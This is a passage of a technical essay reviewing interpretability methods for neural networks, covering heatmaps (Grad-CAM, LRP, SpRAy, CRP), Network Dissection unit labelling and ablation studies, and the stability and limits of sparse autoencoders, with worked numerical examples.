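These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last round. The husky-or-wolf network relied on the background, and Grad-CAM helped people discover this. After seeing at most 15 heatmaps, they could predict the network's behaviour on new images. This contradicts the claim that local explanations can't reveal a general rule. But Grad-CAM's advantage on leaves wasn't statistically significant over the three rounds, and none of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Gradient times input, which represents LRP's basic rule, had no significant benefit on any task.

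Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox heatmaps failed because they show which regions of an image the network relies on, but not which features of those regions matter. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether their shape, width or colour matters. If it highlights the snow behind a wolf, the user can tell what matters without further explanation. As evidence, they report that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain it.

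### Clustering the heatmaps

The people in these studies saw at most 15 heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which uses software to sort a much larger number. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

SpRAy computes LRP heatmaps for all the images of interest and shrinks them to a coarser grid by adding up neighbouring values. It then measures how similar the heatmaps are to each other and looks for groups. Suppose there are four heatmaps, A to D. A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D. B and C have a similarity of 0.1, and the other pairs have none. Put these similarities in a matrix S, and let R be a diagonal matrix containing the total of each row of S. The simplest form of spectral clustering computes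 the eigenvalues of

L = R − S

which here are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The number of eigenvalues close to zero, before the jump to 2, gives the number of groups. The corresponding eigenvectors show which heatmaps belong to which group. L is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are also its singular values, and this supposedly local approach ends with the same kind of matrix factorisation as the SVD methods.

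A person then inspects each group. SpRAy is best known for revealing that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on the photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates the method on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros fell into two clusters, one for images the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. The 2019 paper also applied SpRAy to a network playing *Video Pinball*, where clustering the heatmaps separated phases of the game more clearly than clustering the screen images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets by plotting the eigenvectors in two dimensions, so a person can look for groups by eye.

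With SpRAy, users don't have to suspect the tag in advance, which was the main difficulty in the spurious-cue study. Images with the tag are already in the collection, and their heatmaps form a group of their own. SpRAy works best when the cue is in a consistent place. If a tag could appear anywhere, the heatmaps of tagged images might be no more similar to each other than to the rest. SpRAy also depends on LRP to show the cue. If LRP uses a positive-only rule that reproduces the outlines of objects, SpRAy could group images by what they contain instead of how the network classifies them.

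### Heatmaps for hidden units

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the question of what the network detects in a highlighted region. It runs LRP from the class score but passes relevance only through chosen hidden units, so the heatmap shows which parts of the input contributed to the score through those units.

In the small two-input network from earlier sections, letting relevance through only the first hidden unit gives x₁ and x₂ relevances of 6 and 0, and letting it through only the second gives −8 and 5. LRP calculates both pairs but shows only their sum, while CRP shows them separately. If one unit responded to pointed ears and the other to red fur, a user could see with CRP how much each contributed. A person still has to find out what the units respond to, usually from example images.

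In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) criticize CRP for depending on the class score and often needing a predefined set of concepts, which they say produces fragmented explanations of individual classes. Their alternative uses one unit of analysis throughout, a vector paired with a heatmap. The vector contains the activations of every channel at one position in a layer, or at one token in a vision transformer. The heatmap, which they call an instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), shows which pixels of the input image produced the vector.

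For convolutional networks, they compute the heatmaps with Sharing Ratio Decomposition, the method that Han and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose a vector v is the sum of contributions uᵢ from positions in the layer below. Each position's share is

μᵢ = (uᵢ · v) / (v · v)

If v = (3, 4) and the contributions are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The heatmap for v is the sum of the heatmaps from the layer below, weighted by these shares. At the input, each pixel is its own heatmap. To explain a class, the method combines the last layer's heatmaps using weights adapted from Grad-CAM.

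The local results are good but the improvement is small. On 752 ImageNet photographs, the medium-resolution version scored 0.206 for faithfulness on VGG-16, compared with 0.199 for LayerCAM, 0.175 for Grad-CAM and 0.098 for LRP's z-plus rule. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.142, and the other three, in the same order, scored 0.135, 0.128 and 0.012. The full-resolution version was the most stable method under small changes to the image, but its faithfulness was only 0.069 on VGG-16 and 0.082 on ResNet-50, well below Grad-CAM's.

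For the global part, Kim, Han and Kwak used sparse autoencoders to find features in a vision transformer, and AttnLRP to trace each feature to the pixels that activate it. Attention mixes the tokens, so a feature may be most active in a place unrelated to its meaning. One feature was active at apparently arbitrary positions, but its heatmaps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The researchers also restored patches to a blank image, and a feature's activation generally returned faster when they followed the heatmaps' ranking than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. People usually classify LRP as a local method, but here it explains a feature across many images.

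The last part links concepts between layers. It groups a layer's vectors into clusters, uses each cluster's centre as a concept, and measures how much each concept contributes to those in a later layer. For a photograph misclassified as a boxer dog, the resulting graph showed one chain of concepts leading to "tiger cat" and a competing one leading to "boxer". The researchers measured the contributions with Integrated Gradients, to which the impossibility theorem applies because the method is complete and linear. But they chose it after removing and restoring concepts in 100 images and checking the effect on later layers, the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

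The graph describes an approximation of the network. In the ResNet-50 layers reported, the part of each vector that the concepts left out was, on average, 37% to 69% as long as the vector. This missing part could affect the prediction without the graph showing it.

### Limits of the heatmap and limits of its use

Explanations of single predictions give a narrow view of the network partly because users look at too few heatmaps. If a spurious cue appears in 2% of images, a user who checks ten at random has an 82% chance of missing it. With 150 images, the chance falls to about 5%. SpRAy makes it practical to check thousands, so missing a visible cue in the training set is mostly due to how people use heatmaps.

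More heatmaps don't help when a heatmap can't represent the information needed. For example, two networks could produce identical heatmaps for every image, highlighting the same background, even though one responds to the snow in it and the other to its blur. Telling them apart requires information about the hidden units, as in CRP and the iERF framework, or an experiment that sharpens the background and measures the new score. Heatmaps also don't show how the score would respond to a large change in the image.

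Even an ideal collection of heatmaps would cover only the kinds of images that its heatmaps explain. This limitation is a weak argument for the alternatives, because Network Dissection and the peephole method also depend on their input images.

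## How does Network Dissection label the parts of a network, and does a label say what a part does?

Heatmaps don't show which features of a highlighted region matter. Network Dissection is a method for identifying what individual units in a network respond to. It labels a unit "lamp" or "snow" by comparing where the unit is active with where people have marked lamps or snow in a collection of images. The label describes what activates the unit, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise lamps. Testing that requires interfering with the unit.

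### From feature map to label

The Broden collection that Bau and colleagues assembled has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to entire images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

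The procedure for each unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image by bilinear interpolation, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
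4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept's marked region by the number in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). Both counts are totals over all images with labels of the same type, such as textures.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, lamps cover 400, and the two overlap on 60. Together they cover 100 + 400 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the IoU is 60/440, or 0.136. This is more than three times the cut-off, so the unit is labelled "lamp" if no other concept scores higher. But the mask covers only 15% of the lamp pixels, and 40% of the mask lies on something else.

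A score of 0.136 is not unusual. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show ResNet units with scores from 0.087 to 0.293. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that the cut-off is surprisingly low and that nobody explains it. A unit can pass with very little agreement. If the mask and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units get labels but not how networks compare with each other. This is good support for the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that any particular label is accurate.

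Low scores are partly due to the fixed threshold. The mask covers roughly 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of them can't score above 0.1, even if the entire mask lies inside it. The IoU cut-off is also well above chance. If a mask and an unrelated concept each covered 0.5% of the pixels, their expected IoU would be about 0.0025.

A unit that outlines objects badly may still detect them well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes and found a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. When they used the unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects, accuracy was 85.6% on a balanced test where guessing gets 50%, even though "airplane" was never one of the network's training labels.

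In the 2017 paper, raters also judged the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a word or phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), breaks the 71% down by type of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the object labels in that layer but only 39% of the texture labels.

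### Rotating the axes

Before Network Dissection, researchers had reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If so, labelling single units would be arbitrary. Network Dissection tested this with the rotation experiment described in the first section. Randomly rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer led to an 80% drop in the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit, but didn't change the predictions.

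Suppose one unit has activation a and responds to lamps, while another has activation b and responds to beds. A 45-degree rotation replaces these activations with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The first mixture responds to both lamps and beds, so neither label fits it well. But adding the two mixtures and dividing by √2 gives back a, so the rotation preserves the information about lamps.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations without the reverse rotation. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the later layers from scratch. The network classified 365 kinds of scene with 51.9% accuracy using the original activations and 51.7% using rotated ones. When they repeated the rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, the number of matched concepts fell in both.

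Training therefore seems to align some concepts with single units, though classification doesn't require it. Accuracy can also rise while interpretability falls. When batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, was added to AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of matched concepts fell markedly. The number of labels measures how well the units line up with the listed concepts, and a network with fewer labels may represent just as much information.

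### Removing units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested how removing particular units affects the scene-recognition VGG-16. They set units in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and ranked all 512 by how much removing each one alone hurt recognition of a given scene. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects below on separate images.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
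|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would get 50% in the first column of figures and 0.27% in the second. The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

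These results show that a few units in this layer account for most of the network's ability to recognise a given scene. They are weaker evidence that the labels describe what the units do, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them hurt recognition and only then looked at the labels. The snow unit might matter for ski resorts because it also responds to something other than snow.

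An experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches tests the labels more directly. The researchers chose the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for trees. Removing these units cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 door units on could add doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

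The labels correctly predicted what the units would do in these cases. But nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other units also produce trees, and the door units' effect depended on their surroundings. A generator also runs in the opposite direction from a classifier. Its tree units help create a tree, while a classifier's tree units respond to one already in the photograph and may have no effect on the score.

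### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether the units that are easiest to interpret are worth studying. They measured how strongly a unit favours one class:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

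Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, because removing more selective units did not consistently do more harm to a network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

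Their measure covers classes, not concepts like snow, and they say their results may not extend to such features. They also measured harm over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can hide large losses in single classes. Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy over 365 scene classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only about 0.06 points.

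For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for the "waterfall" class when a waterfall unit was removed. The largest loss among 365 classes will be above zero by chance alone, so these figures need a comparison. When the researchers rotated the layer and removed random directions instead, the largest losses were smaller.

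Selectivity did predict the largest loss in any one class, and a unit's best IoU predicted it less strongly. In another test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which scene would show the largest loss when a unit was removed, using only the unit's IoU scores for all the concepts. They trained it on three AlexNets and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38.67% of the units. This is the best evidence that Network Dissection's scores contain information about a unit's role in a classifier. But the trained classifier was still wrong for most units, and it used the whole list of scores, while a user normally sees one label.

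Both sides relied mainly on removing one unit at a time, which *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) criticizes because units can be redundant. As with the beaks and tails of the cartoon birds, removing one of two interchangeable units may change nothing. Redundancy is a realistic concern because the VGG-16 had several units for some concepts. Removing units in groups helps address it. In AlexNet, removing the ten units most damaging to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random did negligible harm.

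The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation, just as the effect of deleting pixels depends on what replaces them. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation hurt their networks' performance more than setting it to zero.

### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list, so a unit that responds to something else gets the closest available label or none. One AlexNet unit that a person described as responding to "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk", and another that raters took for a window detector was labelled "chequered". Labels in the first layer got low approval because Broden's colours and textures don't describe most of what those units detect.

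The 2020 study used a longer list of 1,825 concepts, including some such as the top or left half of an object. Only 93 of them matched a unit in VGG-16's last convolutional layer: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network may still represent the other concepts by spreading each one over several units.

Another neural network, rather than people, marked the concepts in those images. Its average IoU on a standard set of scenes was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, so a unit could score low because the marking network made mistakes. Barrancos objected to autoencoders because they explain one network with another, and that objection also applies to Network Dissection here. It is weaker in this case because anyone can check an outline by looking at the photograph.

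CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to estimate how well each word on a list fits each whole image. It then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. The list can contain any words, and nobody has to outline objects in the images. But without marked pixels, the method can't distinguish whether lamps or bedside tables activate the unit if the two always appear together.

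### Units that respond to several things

In the worked example, 40 of the unit's 100 pixels weren't on lamps. They could be scattered or nearly all on snow. Suppose snow covers 200 pixels and the unit's mask includes 35 of them. The IoU for snow is then 35/265, or 0.132, just below the 0.136 for lamps. Network Dissection reports only the concept with the higher IoU, so it labels the unit a lamp detector and omits snow.

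Zhou and colleagues show one such unit in GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, found that most of the units they analysed in a late layer of the classifier Inception V3 were mixed to some degree. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

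One response is to allow labels that combine concepts, as Mu and Andreas did in 2020. The label "lamp OR snow" covers 600 pixels in the example, 95 of them in the mask, so its IoU is 95/605, or 0.157. The combined label scores higher than either word alone and describes the unit better. But allowing more combinations can't lower the best score on a given set of images, so some long labels will score highest because they fit coincidences in those images. Scoring the chosen label on new images would reveal this.

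O'Mahony and colleagues keep the labels simple but apply them to directions, which mix many units, instead of to single units. To find the directions, they take the 100 images that activate a unit most, group them by their activations across the entire layer, and average each group. Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports, and the method found a separate direction for each. Eight people then looked at sets of images for directions from the layer's first eight units, and they always picked out the image that didn't belong. This is encouraging but small-scale evidence that directions can be easier to name than units. It shows only that the images have something in common, because the study didn't remove a direction to test its effect on the network.

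### Testing the score itself

Labelling methods use many scores to decide whether a label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of these scores into a common form and tested them. They treat a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so recall is the share of the unit's active cases that contain the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's cases in which the unit is active. For the lamp unit, recall is 60/100, or 0.6, and precision is 60/400, or 0.15.

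One example is a unit that responds to pets. In the test images, it is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right label.

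To test this on real networks, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct label for each unit and corrupted it in two ways. They removed the label from a random half of the cases that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. Separately, they added it to random other cases until twice as many had it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall after either change. The table gives the percentage of units for which it did, averaged over several vision and language models.

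| Score | Half the cases removed | Cases doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| WPMI | 95.89% | 58.84% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including IoU. WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others; CLIP-Dissect uses a version of it. Using real broader categories instead of random additions gave essentially the same results.

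The human ratings from 2017 have the same flaw as recall. The raters saw only the images that activated a unit most, so their approval roughly measures recall. If a unit responded only to dogs, they would have to accept the label "animal" for its top images, because every dog is an animal. The 71% approval for the last layer therefore can't rule out labels that are too broad.

IoU did less well than correlation on units whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, which each stand for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing each activation to "on" or "off", and that no single threshold suits every unit.

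Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. It supports Network Dissection's choice of IoU but not its cut-off of 0.04. The tests also cover only which inputs activate a unit, so a label could pass all of them for a unit even if later layers don't use its output.

### How the method is detached from data

Barrancos criticizes Network Dissection for being disconnected from data. As the first section explained, "data" here could mean either the training data or the individual image.

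The labels reflect the training data, even when the method doesn't use it. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects and trained it further on scenes. A unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls, and only 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. A network trained to colour grey images, which had never received coloured images as input, had almost no colour units.

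The list of concepts may still not suit the training data. To label the parts of a network that analyzes X-rays, someone would first have to mark the relevant features on a set of X-rays. But the images can come from the same collection as the training data rather than a separate one like Broden. Bau and colleagues did this in 2020, using photographs held out from the classifier's training.

Other calculations can supply part of what a permanent label leaves out about an individual image. In a network like ResNet, which averages its feature maps before a single final layer, a unit's contribution to a class score is its average activation times its weight for that class. A user could list the largest contributions for one photograph next to the units' labels, and Zhou and colleagues use labelled units to explain single predictions. The label may still be wrong for that photograph. When the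 lamp unit is active, a given pixel in its mask has a 40% chance of not being on a lamp.

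## What do autoencoders add, and does explaining one network with another make the explanation opaque?

Network Dissection gives each unit one label, which is a poor fit for polysemantic units, such as one that responds to both apples and sports. A sparse autoencoder instead searches a layer's activations for directions that are each active on only a few inputs, in the hope that each direction has a single meaning. Barrancos and others say this makes explanations less transparent, because the autoencoder is itself a small neural network. But that network is simple enough to inspect. It is much harder to tell whether the directions the autoencoder finds are the ones the original network uses.

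### More features than dimensions

A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more than n features by using directions that aren't perpendicular, as long as only a few are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart: "wheel" at (1, 0), "fur" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "snow" at (−0.5, −0.87). When only fur is present, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). We can measure how strongly this vector points in each feature's direction by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, which gives 1 for fur and about −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only fur.

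The arrangement works less well when features occur together. When wheel and fur are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two positive measurements correspond to the right features, but at half their strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0).

No pair of perpendicular axes can separate these three features, because directions 120 degrees apart can't line up with axes 90 degrees apart. If one axis points along wheel, for example, the other measures 0.87 for fur and −0.87 for snow, so it responds to both. If the features are equally common, equally strong and occur one at a time, an SVD of the activations wouldn't favour the wheel axis, because the two singular values are the same and any pair of perpendicular axes fits the data equally well.

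Superposition would explain why so many units are polysemantic, but polysemantic units don't prove that superposition occurs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues point out that units in an untrained network may be polysemantic too.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder takes an activation vector x, encodes it as a vector of features z, and uses z to compute an approximation x̂ of the original:

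z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned biases, and f is a function such as ReLU. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding number in z is that feature's strength. In the three-feature example, the rows of E and the columns of D would be the three directions, and both biases would be zero.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of

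‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Training also keeps every column of D at length one. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer, without using any fewer features.

There are usually many more features than units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, which is 32 times the layer's 2,304 dimensions. The main variants differ in how they limit the number of active features:

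- ReLU autoencoders use the penalty above.
- TopK keeps the k largest values in z and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero.
- Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested sets of features, and training requires the smaller sets to reconstruct the activations by themselves.

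*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training activations. This limit applies to all these variants.

An autoencoder's features come without names. To name a feature of a vision model, a researcher can look at the images that activate it most. Language models have too many features for this, so another language model usually writes the names. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of the new texts activated it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

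This test can miss a description that is too broad, as can the human ratings of Network Dissection's labels. For example, it could miss that "animals" is too broad for a dog feature, because few of the randomly chosen texts that don't activate the feature would mention any other animal.

### Does the explainer need explaining?

Barrancos worries that an explainer that itself needs explaining would start "a potential cycle of explanations". SVD is supposed to avoid this because it is established mathematics rather than "learned heuristics".

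The decoder is the part of the autoencoder that a user reads, and it contains no hidden computation. It computes x̂ = Dz + c, adding up fixed directions, each multiplied by its strength. Anyone can print a direction, remove it from the sum and see exactly how the reconstruction changes. An SVD of the activations also rebuilds them as a weighted sum of fixed directions.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write several methods as versions of one problem. Let each row of a matrix A be one activation vector. The task is to find directions D and strengths Z that minimise

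‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

The methods differ in what they allow D and Z to be:

- K-means clustering allows each activation vector only one direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD of the activations after subtracting their mean, requires perpendicular directions.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in D or Z.
- A sparse autoencoder uses a small network to compute Z and allows only a few nonzero strengths per input.

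This is why some of the methods that Barrancos lists as needing an extra model are closer to SVD than to autoencoders. One of them, ICE, finds its concepts with NMF according to the thesis and with PCA according to Fel and colleagues, and neither is a neural network. The peephole method's own clustering step also fits a model to data.

The encoder is the only neural part of a sparse autoencoder, and it is usually a single layer. Fel and colleagues observe that one step of NMF's optimisation is similar to a linear layer followed by a ReLU. Running many steps therefore resembles using a deeper encoder than the autoencoder's, so if a ReLU layer were enough to make an explanation opaque, NMF's explanations would be even more opaque.

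The objection does apply to the naming step, where a large language model writes the descriptions. A person can check any one description against the texts that activate its feature, but can't check all 73,728.

Barrancos is also right that SVD is easier to verify. The matrices E and D for the Gemma layer contain about 340 million numbers, and training again is not guaranteed to produce the same ones. SVD gives the same answer every time, apart from signs and tied singular values. In Lipton's terms, the autoencoder has less algorithmic transparency.

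### What the reconstruction leaves out

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder with 160 active features explained 85% of the variance in Gemma's activations, leaving 15% that no feature captured. If a network relied on a hospital's text tag and the tag's direction was in that remainder, a person could inspect every feature without finding it.

Researchers measure how much the missing part matters by replacing x with x̂ in the model and recording how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. They usually compare this with the rise caused by replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2, zeros raise it to 10, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.4. The reconstruction avoids 95% of the increase caused by zeros, but the loss is still 20% higher than normal. The percentage is high because replacing the activations with zeros does so much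 damage.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict a large fraction of the autoencoder's error, which means the error isn't just noise. The paper also discusses evidence that the error levels off above zero as autoencoders grow, so adding more features may not remove it.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They set each autoencoder's total number of features and number of active features to match the data. Three of the four variants explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth variant, TopK, found 99.9% of the true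 directions, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. All four variants then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. A feature that is seldom active contributes little to the average error, so an autoencoder can miss it and still explain most of the variance. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for rare behaviour.

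### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The two differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

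They matched the features one to one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% of about 131,000 features did. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

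Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. That feature's closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A single training run can miss features that people would find easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

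In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. That average is higher than the figures for Pythia and Llama, but the autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule used only the decoder. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller autoencoders agree more.

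The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing them still did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable features did much more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

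The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the activation space. The runs may therefore find the same region but divide it differently, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. SVD has this problem when singular values are tied, as in the example with wheels, fur and snow, but the tie is visible in the singular values. A single autoencoder doesn't show which features are unstable, so anyone who wants to make a claim about a particular feature needs to train several.

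The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction nearly as good as the reference's, but matching its features took much more data. The table shows the percentage of features shared with the reference for Gemma-2-2B, using the same 0.7 threshold.

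| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures may even be too high. In two of the three pairs of matching features that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, which would make their features more alike.

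### More stable features for vision models

Autoencoders for vision models have the same problem. Fel and colleagues trained several kinds on DINOv2, a vision transformer, and repeated each run with four seeds. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between two sets of directions after the best one-to-one matching.

They propose archetypal autoencoders, in which every direction must be a weighted average of real activations. With few enough real activations to average, this is practical even for a large dataset, so they first used K-means to reduce ImageNet's activations to 32,000 typical ones. If C contains those typical activations, the directions are

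D = WC + Λ

where every row of W is non-negative and adds up to 1. (Directions are rows of D here, not columns.) Λ allows each direction to move slightly away from the averages. The version with Λ is called relaxed.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
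| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The method in the last row is nearly as stable as the two variants of NMF and reconstructs the activations about as well as TopK. But some of its stability may come from the starting point. In the paper's code outline, W starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zeros, so each direction begins at one of the typical activations. If the runs share these activations, they also start with the same directions, while ordinary autoencoders start with random ones.

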